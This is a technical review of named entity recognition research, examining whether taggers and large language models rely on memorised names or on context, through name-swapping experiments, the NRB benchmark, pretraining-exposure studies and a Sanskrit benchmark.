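| Name fits several types | The flight to Kisumu leaves in two hours. | We talked about Kisumu. |

A correct label for Kisumu in the flight sentence suggests that a tagger can use context, and a correct label in "We talked about Anna Berg" suggests that it can use the form of a name. If both clues are strong, a correct answer doesn't show which one the tagger used. A tagger can only rely on memory from its training labels or pretraining when both are weak, so even one that made perfect use of context would probably find more seen names than unseen ones.

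A name and its context can also give conflicting clues. Obama is a city in Japan as well as a president's surname, and a tagger that labels it a person in "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture" has relied on the name despite clear context. To find out which clue a tagger relies on, researchers change or hide one and keep the other.

### Training on random names

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, replaced the mentions in ACE 2005 with random strings of words, in both the training and test sets. They then trained a BERT tagger with a CRF layer on the altered text. They did this in two ways:

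- Name permutation gives each distinct name one random string and uses it everywhere. Every "Putin" might become "the united". The strings have no pattern that reveals a type, but the tagger can still memorise them.
- Mention permutation draws a new string for every occurrence, so one "Putin" becomes "the united" and the next becomes "which girl". Memorising strings no longer helps, and the tagger has only the context.

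They chose ACE because it marks descriptions and pronouns, such as "the president" and "he", as well as names. CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes mark only names. If a random string replaced the subject of "concluded his talks" in those corpora, the context wouldn't show whether the original was "Putin", which should be marked, or "the president", which shouldn't. In this experiment, "mention" therefore includes names, descriptions and pronouns, and 58.4% of the test mentions also occur in training.

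| Data | Seen recall | Unseen recall | Gap in points | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.1 | 79.1 | 10.0 | 81.8 |
| Name permutation | 76.3 | 46.7 | 29.6 | 62.3 |
| Mention permutation | none seen | 54.0 | – | 51.6 |

Name permutation lowered recall by 13 points on seen mentions and by 32 points on unseen ones, tripling the gap between them. This is strong evidence that BERT's recall on unseen mentions depends heavily on what they look like. Recall fell much further on unseen organisations (from 76.6% to 27.8%) than on unseen people (from 85.2% to 62.3%).

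The tagger could also use context. With mention permutation, which left context as the only clue, it still found and correctly typed 54% of the mentions. But Lin and colleagues had trained it on data in which only context helped identify mentions. A tagger trained on ordinary names might rely less on the same contexts.

Lin and colleagues also conclude that having many test names in the training data makes a tagger worse at generalising, because it learns to memorise instead. Their evidence is that unseen recall was higher with mention permutation than with name permutation. However, the two recall figures come from different sets of mentions. With name permutation, the unseen group is the roughly 42% of test mentions that didn't occur in the original training set. With mention permutation, it is practically the whole test set, and its precision and recall give an F1 of 51.6, the same as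 the overall score. The additional mentions are ones that recur, such as pronouns and famous names, and their contexts may just be easier. Scoring both taggers on the same mentions would be a fairer test.

Another experiment reduced the variety of contexts. The team kept only some of the training sentences, duplicated them, and filled the copies with names of the same type from the full training set. For people, organisations and places with a government, keeping more than 30% of the sentences did not significantly improve scores. When the team kept every sentence and varied the number of names, scores continued to rise as they added more names. Beyond a moderate amount, extra training text therefore seems to help BERT mainly by supplying more names.

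Replacing names with random strings can produce sentences that nobody could label. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) point out in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* that in "James won the league", the name is the only clue to whether the winner is a person or a team. They add that artificial word sequences differ from BERT's pretraining text, which could lower its scores for a reason unrelated to names.

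Lin and colleagues reply that such sentences are common. Someone may tweet only that they liked La La Land, and a reader needs to know the film to recognise its title. To test this on real text, they trained BERT on 5,000 Wikipedia sentences containing titles of films, television series, songs and books. It recalled 86.3% of the seen titles and 71.1% of the unseen ones. This 15-point gap is wider than the original 10 points on ACE but only half as wide as the gap with random strings, a difference they attribute to capital letters and helpful phrases such as "in the film". Name permutation therefore probably exaggerates how hard real names are to recognise, even titles, which have few regular patterns.

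### Taggers given only the word or only its context

*Interpretability Analysis* leaves the text unchanged and limits what each tagger can use. One word-only tagger classifies each word from its GloVe vector. A context-only recurrent tagger leaves out the target word and combines a summary of the words before it with a summary of the words after it.

BERT mixes the word and its context at every layer, so they are harder to separate. The team made the word-only version by fine-tuning BERT on single words. For the context-only version, they fine-tuned BERT normally, then replaced one word at a time with an unused token during testing.

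The table gives F1 over single words rather than whole mentions. The training data was CoNLL-2003 for the first two columns and MUC-6 for the third.

| Tagger | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, word and context | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| GloVe, word only | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| Recurrent, context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| BERT, word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
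| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

Taggers score higher with the word alone than with the context alone in every case, though for BERT the difference is small outside CoNLL-2003. The team concludes that taggers mostly learn which words are names and what type each name is.

BERT's low context-only scores come partly from labelling too many ordinary words as names. On Wikipedia, hiding the word left recall about the same (76.2%, against 75.1% for the full tagger), but precision fell from 75.4% to 39.7%. Hiding a word also hides its capital letter, which is one of the best signs in English that the word belongs to a name. On CoNLL-2003, ignoring entity type, word-only BERT has an F1 of 95.1 and context-only BERT has 60.1.

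Hiding a word also gives BERT unnatural input, because the unused token never appeared during fine-tuning. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation. The context-only recurrent tagger had no such mismatch, because it learned from context alone, but it still scored 17 points below the simple GloVe tagger on CoNLL-2003.

In another respect, the context-only scores are too high, because the method hides one word at a time and leaves the rest of a longer name visible. In one test sentence, the company name "Sangetsu Co Ltd" appears as "Sangetsu Co" followed by a blank. Filling the blank requires knowledge of company names and hardly depends on the rest of the sentence.

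Some useful contexts are also specific to the corpus, like the sports results in CoNLL-2003. In its test set, 32% of the words in organisation names occur in sports scores. In MUC-6, 35% of the words in people's names follow a title such as "Mr."

To find out how much a tagger relies on the word and on its context when it has both, the team built a recurrent version with an adjustable weight, called a gate, for each. For words inside names, the context gate averaged 0.906 whether the answer was right or wrong, while the word gate averaged 0.831 for right answers and 0.651 for wrong ones. This fits the conclusion that success depends mainly on the word, but it is only a correlation. A tagger might give an unfamiliar word a low weight because the word is uninformative.

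The context may still contain unused information. The two context-only taggers were often right about different words. If a program could always choose whichever of the two was right, its F1 on CoNLL-2003 would be 83.7, far above their separate scores of 59.8 and 51.6. This is an upper limit, since no real program can always tell which tagger is right, and a second guess among five labels will sometimes be correct by luck.

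### People guessing from context

A tagger can't be expected to identify a type from context that doesn't reveal it. In the same study, three annotators per sentence therefore chose a label for a hidden word. Each could select more than one label, and the label with the most votes counted as the group's answer.

The team sampled 20 words that the context-only recurrent tagger had labelled correctly and 200 that it had labelled wrongly. People were right on 17 of the 20. On the other 200, the results were:

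| People's answer from context alone | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 23.5% |
| Most votes for a wrong label | 111 | 55.5% |
| No majority | 42 | 21.0% |

Most of the tagger's errors were therefore on words that people couldn't label from context either. One sentence described Alessandra Mussolini as the granddaughter of "[hidden word]'s Fascist dictator". People guessed that the hidden word was a person, but it was "Italy". The context was grammatical and fairly detailed but still led them to the wrong type.

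The 23.5% comes from a sample of cases that were hard for the tagger, so it does not estimate how well people do in general. The context-only tagger found 52.1% of the words in names. Weighting the two samples by that figure suggests that people would label about 55% correctly. This estimate is very rough, because one sample has only 20 words and both include some words outside names.

Annotators given only the hidden words labelled 132 of the same 200 correctly. Many of their errors came from CoNLL's conventions, such as labelling Philadelphia an organisation when it means a sports team. The sample again favours the word over the context, because the team had chosen sentences where the tagger failed to label the word correctly from context.

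With the word hidden, BERT was right on 65.9% of the 47 cases that people got right and on 49.3% of the rest. The team suggests that it got some cases that people missed because it had learned similar contexts from the training data. Human performance is therefore not a strict limit on what a tagger can get from context, at least when the test text resembles the training text.

### Replacing names with names from other countries

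In *Entity-Switched Datasets* (Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues, 2020), the same four researchers kept each sentence the same and changed the name to another real one. They collected common names from the 15 most populous countries, replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with a single name, and tested three taggers. They repeated this with 20 names for each set of names. Full names replaced full names, and surnames replaced surnames. They did not change the training data.

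Average recall on the words in people's names was:

| Names in the test set | Recurrent, GloVe | Recurrent, GloVe and letters | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Common US names | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| India | 99.5 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Ethiopia | 96.8 | 98.6 | 90.6 |
| Nigeria | 92.2 | 96.6 | 90.2 |
| Harder US names | 87.4 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Indonesia | 84.6 | 91.0 | 85.8 |
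| Vietnam | 78.2 | 78.5 | 84.2 |

The harder US names include Native American and African American names, and names that are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown.

Precision hardly changed, so the taggers were missing names rather than adding false ones. The sentences are identical in every row apart from the names, so the names must account for the differences in scores. If the taggers had relied mainly on context, the scores would have been much closer.

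Replacing the original names with common US ones raised recall. New names are therefore not always harder, and a name with a very familiar form can be easier than the one it replaces. (The study doesn't separate seen from unseen names, and common US first names and surnames may well occur in the training data.)

Country averages hide large differences between names. The GloVe tagger's F1 was only 37.9 with "My On", a Vietnamese name made up of two English words. Leaving out that one name would raise the tagger's Vietnamese average from 84.2 to 86.6. Its F1 was similarly low, at 37.8, with "Trinity Washington", from the harder US set.

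In another test, the team also replaced locations and organisations, using only Indian or only Vietnamese names. BERT's recall across all entity types fell from 93.3% to 87.8% with Indian names and 81.5% with Vietnamese ones. Some errors occurred despite clear context. The GloVe tagger labelled "Ha Long Bay" a person directly after the words "Bottom team", and labelled the newspaper "Tien Phong" a person directly after the word "newspaper".

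Swaps like these can create implausible sentences. A person can withdraw money from the Bank of America but not from the New York Times, although both are organisations. Agarwal and colleagues therefore sorted organisations by hand into groups such as banks, airlines and newspapers, and replaced each with another from the same group. Some oddities remained, such as an "Italian newspaper" with a Vietnamese name. They note that the GloVe tagger correctly labelled people with Indian and Vietnamese names after the word "German", so a mismatch in nationality doesn't seem to cause the errors.

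Less careful swaps fail fairly often. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) drew random replacements of the same language and type for 140 passages, and only 97 passed review. Choosing replacements from similar contexts raised this to 107. Bad sentences could therefore explain part of a fall in score after random swapping. This matters less for the comparison between countries, because Agarwal and colleagues put the names of US and Vietnamese people into the same sentences.

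*RockNER* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) automates name swapping by replacing names with others of the same class from the Wikidata database. It also uses a language model to change words in the context, so it tests how models use both the name and the context.

*Evaluating Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition through Robustness Testing* (Mathews, 2025) suggests that, for BERT, a name's ambiguity may be a bigger problem than its national origin. A model trained on CoNLL-2003 maintained high scores on people when tested on invented sentences with names from different regions. It had more trouble with names that are also common words, such as "Mark" and "Will".

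### Names that point to the wrong type

Ghaddar and colleagues wanted to measure name regularity bias, the tendency to follow the form of a name and disregard its context. They looked for real sentences in which the name is misleading but the context is clear, rather than swapping names artificially.

They began with Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list different subjects that share a name. The page for "Bromwich", for example, links to West Bromwich, its football club and a rugby player called Kenny Bromwich. They took sentences from the linked articles and ran both the Stanford tagger and a simple context-only tagger on each. The context-only tagger removed the name and calculated which type best fitted the neighbouring words.

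A sentence entered the test set, called NRB, if the Stanford tagger was confidently wrong and the context-only tagger was clearly right. The team used only single capitalised words to make name boundaries easy to find. A person then checked the sentences and removed 1.3%, which left 5,275.

The team also built a control set of 5,192 sentences that contain the same names and that both taggers had labelled correctly. For example, where NRB uses Obama as the name of a city, the control set uses it for the president. Low scores on both sets would suggest that Wikipedia's style was the problem, whereas low scores on NRB alone would suggest that the names were.

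These are the F1 scores after training on CoNLL-2003:

| Tagger | CoNLL-2003 test set | NRB | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent with Flair | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| Recurrent with ELMo | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| Recurrent with BERT vectors | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| Fine-tuned BERT base | 92.2 | 75.5 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuned BERT large | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

The taggers scored within about one point of each other on the ordinary test set but 48 points apart on NRB. They found the boundaries of more than 99% of the NRB names, so nearly all their errors on NRB came from assigning the wrong type.

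Fine-tuned BERT did twice as well as a recurrent tagger that used BERT's vectors as fixed input. To find out why, Ghaddar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT after setting all its weights except the word embeddings to random values. Its NRB score fell to about the level of the recurrent taggers. They attribute BERT's advantage to pretraining, which requires it to use context to fill in missing words, and suggest that brief fine-tuning preserves this tendency.

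The Stanford tagger found about 440,000 occurrences of the ambiguous names, and the team set thresholds to keep roughly the 5,000 most difficult. NRB therefore doesn't show how often misleading names cause errors in ordinary text. It may also be unfair to the recurrent taggers, if they tend to make the same mistakes as the Stanford tagger. The control set has the opposite bias, since it contains only sentences that the Stanford tagger got right, but it still rules out the explanation that the taggers couldn't handle Wikipedia.

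### Training taggers to rely less on the name

Ghaddar and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias without adding new data. They used three methods, separately and together:

- Masking adds copies of training sentences in which a mask token replaces the name, so the tagger has to predict the type from context.
- Freezing leaves the lower half of BERT as it was after pretraining, to preserve what it learned about context.
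- Adversarial noise makes the name itself an unreliable clue.

The noise method chooses a random wrong type for about 80% of the names that have at least three ordinary words before or after them. For example, if New York is a location and the wrong type is person, the method adds a "location to person" vector to the input for New York. With K types there are K(K − 1) such vectors, one for each possible switch.

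Training then minimises two losses. The usual loss, on the correct labels, adjusts the tagger. The second, on the wrong labels, adjusts only the noise vectors and a small extra output layer. The noise is therefore trained to make New York look like a person, while the tagger is still trained to label it a location. The tagger can do so more reliably by using the surrounding words.

The results for BERT large, trained on CoNLL-2003, were:

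| Training | CoNLL-2003 test set | NRB | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 75.6 | 98.6 |
| With masking | 92.9 | 82.9 | 98.4 |
| With freezing | 92.7 | 83.1 | 98.4 |
| With adversarial noise | 92.7 | 86.1 | 98.3 |
| With all three | 92.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 |

All three together removed more than half of the errors on NRB and left F1 on the ordinary test set unchanged. The best model and the original differed on fewer than 20 decisions there.

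The improvement extended beyond sentences that the Stanford tagger had got wrong. Ghaddar and colleagues also shuffled all the names in the CoNLL-2003 test set regardless of type, so that a place name might appear where a person's name belonged. BERT's F1 was 25.5 with ordinary training and 38.6 with all three methods. Many of these sentences have no sensible answer, so the low scores mean little, but the 13-point improvement is still informative.

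The team translated NRB into seven other languages and discarded sentences that changed too much when translated back into English. Fine-tuned BERT models scored between 54 and 72 on these sets, and the three methods added 3 to 10 points. Scores on the ordinary test sets fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points, which the team did not find statistically significant overall.

These experiments measured how well models handled misleading names, not unseen ones. Using context more should help with both, but the results don't show how much the training would narrow the performance gap between seen and unseen names.

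Giving a tagger worked examples doesn't necessarily have the same effect. *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (2022) tested models that receive a few labelled examples with each sentence. These worked examples raised the NRB score from 15.82 to 29.44 when the models had five training examples, but didn't improve it when they had ten. They consistently helped on the control set, which suggests that the models used them to learn about names more than about context.

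### Tests on large language models

In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer models have the same bias. They collected about 12,000 real personal names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For example, the surname "Adomite" is one letter different from the mineral adamite. They removed any name that also belonged to something other than a person in Wikidata.

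The team put each name into five short passages that could describe either a person or the other kind of thing. One passage reports finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site and then mentions a "culprit". GPT-4o wrote the passages, and two people checked that both readings were possible. The team used 200 popular US first names for comparison.

The table gives the share of names that a selection of models recognised as people, with Flair included as an older tagger:

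| Model | Popular names | Ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 81% |
| GPT-5-mini | nearly 100% | 86% |
| Flair | 97% | 83% |

Recognition rates for different kinds of name varied greatly around the average. GPT-5 recognised 87% of the names that resembled places but only 12% of those that resembled minerals. When it failed to recognise a name, it often either labelled the name as the thing it resembled or left it out.

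These results are already out of date for the best models. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash recognised 92% to 93% of the ambiguous names and almost all of the popular ones. They suggest that their benchmark needs to be harder.

This test differs from NRB because its contexts are deliberately ambiguous. An error shows that a model followed the form of the name when the context was unclear, not that it ignored clear evidence. People also found the passages difficult. In a survey, 204 respondents labelled 66% of the ambiguous names as people, along with 40% of well-known names of other things. The survey concentrated on names that the models often got wrong, so the 66% isn't directly comparable with the models' scores.

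Pham and colleagues reply that untrained respondents are a poor standard for a system meant to protect privacy. They also argue that a person who chose the wrong type would probably still notice that the passage contained a name, while the models sometimes missed it. A wrong type can be harmless when the goal is to remove private information, as long as the program still deletes the name.

Name replacement also affects newer models in other tasks. *MemoReason* (2026) gave language models documents with fictitious names and asked questions that required reasoning. Every model did worse on questions whose answers changed with the names. On questions whose answers stayed the same, the change ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. This is only indirect evidence about NER, where a model has to label a name but doesn't have to reason about it. (Zhan and colleagues changed the names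 of the labels instead, which tests what a model remembers from pretraining.)

Instructions can reduce the bias. Pham and colleagues told three models to consider that an unusual phrase might be a person's name and gave one example, in which "Italys" is a woman. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recognised 95% of the ambiguous names, up from 78%, and GPT-5-mini recognised 92%, up from 86%. The example closely resembled the test passages, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary text. But the prompt gave the models no new information about the individual names, so many of the earlier errors must have come from how they weighed the clues.

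## Large language models and names met in pretraining

Most splits count a test name as seen only if it appears in the labelled training set. But a large language model is also pretrained on a huge amount of unlabelled text, so a name counted as unseen may have appeared there. For example, the model can probably identify Kisumu as a city in Kenya even if the name is not in the labelled training set.

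Language models can learn a lot about named entities in pretraining. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested them on factual questions about well-known and niche entities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered more than 98% of the direct questions about well-known entities correctly, and leading models reached 78% on one group of niche entities. Accuracy fell when the questions left out the name, for example from 74.5% to 62.0% for a Qwen model on one group of well-known entities. These results suggest that models rely on an entity's name to recall much of what they know about it, although the tests did not measure NER.

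### Exposure to names, sentences and labels

Pretraining can give a model three different advantages on a test set:

- It may have met the name in other text. This is useful knowledge that carries over to new text about the same person or place, though it can't help with names that first appear after pretraining.
- It may have met the test sentence itself, without labels, along with the rest of the article. That could help with this sentence but not with a new one.
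- It may have met the gold labels, if the pretraining text included a copy of the annotated corpus. A correct answer could then simply be a copy.

The last two are forms of contamination, and they make a score a poor guide to performance on new text. All three can affect CoNLL-2003, because its articles date from 1996 and its annotations from 2003. WNUT-17's developers chose names that were new in 2017, but a model pretrained since then may well have seen the names of places in the dataset's tweets about the Rigopiano avalanche.

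Each kind of exposure needs a different control. New annotations on old text rule out copied labels but not familiar sentences. Sentences written after pretraining rule out both, but they can still mention familiar names. Ruling those out requires new or invented names.

### BERT's exposure to artists and song titles

Epure and Hennequin (2023), in *A Human Subject Study of Named Entity Recognition*, estimated which names had appeared in BERT's pretraining data and compared the model's recall with that of people. They collected about 2,550 music recommendation requests from Reddit, changed them to lower case and removed most of the punctuation. The entity types were artists and works of art, such as songs and albums. Many of these names are hard to spot without capitals. One request lists the artists Sales and Porches next to titles such as "Off and On" and "Mood", with no commas between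 them.

BERT learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books, so they used a name's popularity in Wikipedia to estimate exposure. A program first looked for a matching Wikipedia entry. If S is the set of all named entities in Wikipedia and rank(e) is the position of entity e when they are sorted by popularity, then

exposure(e) = log |S| − log rank(e), or 0 if e is not in Wikipedia

For example, with base-10 logarithms and a list of a million entities, the most popular has an exposure of 6, the thousandth has 3 and the last has 0. The highest values in the corpus all belonged to artists, such as the Beatles and Metallica.

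By this estimate, 43% to 51% of the distinct names in each test set appeared in BERT's pretraining data. Only 11% to 15% appeared in the labelled training data. Between 24% and 30% were known to at least one of the annotators, who weren't allowed to look anything up.

Epure and Hennequin counted a name as exposed if it occurred in the labelled training data or had an exposure above 1. The unexposed group contains names with an exposure of 0 that none of the annotators knew. They left out the rest. Recall was:

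| | Artists: exposed | Artists: unexposed | Gap in points | Works: exposed | Works: unexposed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 86% | 74% | 12 | 81% | 69% | 12 |
| People | 77% | 63% | 14 | 74% | 66% | 8 |

They conclude that BERT relies partly on memorisation but also a lot on context, since it still found about 70% of the unexposed names. The 12-point gap is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how much pretraining contributed by itself, because a name could enter the exposed group through either the labelled data or pretraining.

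The human results make the gap harder to interpret. People had a similar gap for artists, although the groups mostly reflect which names BERT had seen in pretraining. Part of the human gap comes from the design, because the unexposed group leaves out every name an annotator knew. Some unexposed names may also have been harder for both people and BERT, because they look like ordinary words or because the request gives few clues.

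The study attributes BERT's higher recall partly to exposure. If exposure were the main reason, BERT's lead over people should be larger on exposed names. The lead was larger for works of art (7 points on exposed names and 3 on unexposed ones) but slightly smaller for artists (9 points and 11). BERT had also learned from well over a thousand labelled requests. It marked more spans than people did, with lower precision (79% against 82% for artists and 67% against 78% for works), so some of its extra recall probably came from guessing more freely.

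The exposure estimate is also rough. In a manual check of 300 names, the program had handled 82% correctly and linked 14% to the wrong music entry. The estimate measures exposure to an entity, not to a string. The word "sales" certainly appears in BERT's pretraining data, but perhaps never as the name of a band. Exposure to the ordinary word might make the band's name harder to recognise.

### Seen and unseen names in Sanskrit verse

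The Sanskrit benchmark *Padārtha* gives the most direct comparison between fine-tuned models and a large prompted one. Its text, the epic Mahābhārata, has long been public, so a large language model's pretraining data may include both the names and the verses. However, the 18 detailed entity types are new. A Sanskrit scholar assigned them for this benchmark, using a classical Indian system of categories, so no model could have copied these labels from an earlier corpus. This is less certain for the five broad types, because an earlier corpus of the same epic marked people, locations and miscellaneous names.

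The benchmark's developers fine-tuned four neural models on 86,836 labelled mentions. They also prompted three models without fine-tuning, giving each one five worked examples with every passage. This is the full set of recall figures, with seen recall first and unseen recall second:

| Model | Five broad types | Gap in points | 18 detailed types | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | 71.9 / 8.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 / 4.6 | 59.1 |
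| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 80.6 / 24.0 | 56.6 | 72.5 / 18.3 | 54.2 |
| ByT5-Sanskrit, fine-tuned | 81.9 / 22.4 | 59.5 | 71.3 / 13.7 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 81.8 / 25.1 | 56.7 | 75.2 / 21.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B, fine-tuned | 77.0 / 27.2 | 49.8 | 68.4 / 18.8 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 30.4 / 17.8 | 12.6 | 11.9 / 5.2 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B, prompted | 59.3 / 26.5 | 32.8 | 46.5 / 16.1 | 30.4 |
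| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 86.3 / 67.2 | 19.1 | 76.4 / 55.6 | 20.8 |

Gemini found more than twice as many unseen names as any fine-tuned model. It also had the highest recall on seen names, so its smaller gap comes from better recall on unseen ones. Prompted Qwen's gap was small because it missed most names of both kinds.

The two rows for Gemma show that, with the broad types, fine-tuning raised recall by 17.7 points on seen names but by only 0.7 points on unseen names. The labelled data therefore did very little to help Gemma find new names, although it did reduce false predictions, raising precision from 48.0% to 78.7%.

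Gemini's instructions to mark a span when in doubt and to prefer recall over precision may have raised its recall. More than half of Gemini's errors with the broad types were spans that overlapped no name, while about three quarters of MuRIL's errors were missed names. But the prompted Gemma had the same instructions and found only 26.5% of the unseen names. Gemini also had the highest overall F1, at 71.1 against 63.8 for the best fine-tuned model, so it wasn't simply trading precision for recall.

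Greater knowledge of the epic is a likely reason for Gemini's lead. It may have learned from translations and commentaries that a name belongs to a sage or a river, even if it had never seen the benchmark's label for sages or rivers. Better Sanskrit would also help, because the benchmark compares exact surface forms. It therefore counts a known name with a new case ending as unseen, and also a new compound of familiar parts, such as Kuntīputra ("son of Kuntī"). *Mitigating Out-of-Entity Errors in Named Entity Recognition* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of novelty, in which the name's tokens have not appeared in the training samples. Splitting the benchmark this way would show how much of Gemini's advantage depends on recognising familiar parts.

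### Names with an unusual type

The same study looked at 1,227 mentions whose correct detailed type differs from the most frequent type of that surface form. The last column gives the share of the found mentions that had the wrong label:

| Model | Correct | Wrong label | Not found | Wrong, of those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | 8.3% | 25.7% | 66.0% | 76% |
| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 24.2% | 32.6% | 43.2% | 57% |
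| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 32.1% | 36.0% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B, fine-tuned | 25.3% | 27.4% | 47.4% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 12B, prompted | 17.7% | 28.9% | 53.4% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 59.5% | 27.1% | 13.3% | 31% |

*Padārtha* concludes that the fine-tuned models default to the majority type. That is plausible, but the table counts all wrong labels, not only those where the model chose the majority type. The prompted Gemma had no fine-tuning on these labels and still chose the wrong one more often than the fine-tuned version. Some errors must therefore have another source, such as the name's best-known meaning in pretraining, the five examples, or confusion between 18 rather similar categories.

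Another analysis in the study suggests that context matters more than the name. One MuRIL classifier received only the name, and another received the sentence with the name masked. For each mention, the study calculated

information = log₂(probability the classifier gives the correct type) − log₂(frequency of that type in training)

With the detailed types, context supplied an average of 1.19 bits and the name supplied −0.31. A negative value means the name-only classifier did worse on this measure than guessing from the type frequencies.

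Names can be useful even when the average is negative, because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the correct type always has a frequency of 0.5, and a classifier gives it a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.0001 the other time. The classifier is right 90% of the time, but its average is −0.47 bits. A classifier that has memorised names could easily make a few such mistakes on a test set where half the mentions are unseen and many others are ambiguous.

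### What "seen" means for a prompted model

For a fine-tuned model, a seen name is one whose label could affect the model's weights. The Sanskrit labels never changed Gemini's weights. Gemini received only the five examples in its prompt, which a program chose, presumably from the training verses, for their similarity to the passage. A name can therefore count as seen even if its label was not in the prompt.

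Gemini still had a gap of about 20 points, perhaps partly because the examples sometimes contained the name and its label. Names that recur in the epic are also likely to be more common in pretraining text, and the test set includes many rare ones by design. The prompted Gemma had a larger gap, at 33 points with the broad types. This suggests that much of the fine-tuned version's 50-point gap could come from differences between the names, and not only from the model learning their labels.

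A better definition for prompted models would count a mention as seen only if its name and type appear in the examples supplied with that passage. Comparing the same mentions with and without such an example would then measure how much the label helps. The way examples are chosen can also put a prompted model at a disadvantage on new names, even though the model never trained on the labels. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) retrieves examples by matching tokens in the test sentence to tokens in the training data. It notes that models often miss tokens absent from the training data because the search finds no direct match, so it retrieves examples with similar neighbouring words instead.

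Separate NER recall figures for seen and unseen names seem to have been published for only three recent general-purpose models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. All three results come from one epic, in a language that probably makes up little of the models' pretraining text. The gap between seen and unseen recall could be much smaller on English news, but ordinary F1 scores can't show whether it is.

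### Replacing labels with symbols

To test for memorisation, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen, Granite and Gemma families. They concluded from two experiments that the models do not rely on memorised pairs of names and labels.

In the first, they gave the models five examples instead of fine-tuning them. They reasoned that a model that had memorised the labels in pretraining should do well without fine-tuning. All eight models scored far below their fine-tuned versions.

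In the second, they replaced the label names in the data with arbitrary symbols, so that A meant organisation, B person, C location and D miscellaneous. One version of the instructions explained the symbols, and the other left the models to work them out from the training examples. The average changes in F1 were tiny:

| Labels | CoNLL-2003 | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols with explanations | −0.17 | −0.04 |
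| Symbols without explanations | +0.01 | +0.02 |

CleanCoNLL is a corrected version of CoNLL-2003. Researchers have to rebuild it from the original corpus with a set of scripts, so its finished form is unlikely to be in pretraining data. This precaution is sensible but only partial, because the sentences are the same and a model that had memorised the original labels would still be right wherever the correction left them unchanged.

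The symbol test has a more serious weakness, because it leaves every name in place. If LLaMA learned in pretraining that London is a city, fine-tuning only has to teach it that places have the label C, and it can go on labelling London from memory. It has 14,041 training sentences from which to learn four such symbols. The result shows that the models don't need familiar words such as "location" or "person" in their output, but it is almost no evidence about whether they recognise the names. Testing that would require changing the names, as in the name-swapping experiments, or at least reporting recall on seen and unseen names.

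The weak scores with five examples don't rule out memorisation of names either. A model may have learned exactly what a name refers to without having learned which label the annotators would use. Zhan and colleagues attribute many of LLaMA's wrong types to a conflict between its prior knowledge and the annotation rules, and five examples can convey only a few of those rules. Low scores are better evidence against memorised gold labels, since a model that could reproduce those labels wouldn't need the rules. But a model may fail to reproduce something it has stored if the prompt presents it in an unfamiliar format.

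Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) drew a similar distinction for older models in *LinkNER*, arguing that small fine-tuned taggers lack knowledge of unseen names, while large language models lack specialised training in NER. Given a few examples, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of only 67.08 on CoNLL-2003 and 51.15 on OntoNotes. In their system, a fine-tuned tagger therefore finds the names, and the large model chooses a type only when the tagger is uncertain. This uses the large model's knowledge of names without requiring it to learn where annotators place name boundaries.

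The comparison by Zhan and colleagues includes a score of 90.91 on CoNLL-2003 for GPT-3 prompted with examples and a separate verification step, close to the 91.70 of a fine-tuned BERT tagger. Scores without fine-tuning probably depend too much on the prompt to be strong evidence for or against memorisation, although by the reasoning of their first experiment this one would count as a sign of it.

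### Missed names in BERT and LLaMA

Their error analysis offers some evidence that pretraining does help with unfamiliar names. They compared LLaMA 3.1 with BERT-MRC, a BERT system that treats NER as answering a question about each entity type. These are shares of each model's errors on CoNLL-2003:

| Error | BERT-MRC | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a name entirely | 45.5% | 13.7% |
| Right boundaries, wrong type | 29.0% | 38.2% |
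| Marked text that overlaps no name | 11.1% | 25.2% |

The two models have similar F1 scores, 93.04 and 93.85, so LLaMA probably missed far fewer names in absolute terms as well. In one example, BERT-MRC missed the name Marcello Cuttitta in a sentence about Italy recalling him, but LLaMA found it. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to LLaMA's extensive world knowledge. If they are right, the model did use something it had learned about names in pretraining, which fits poorly with their conclusion about memorisation.

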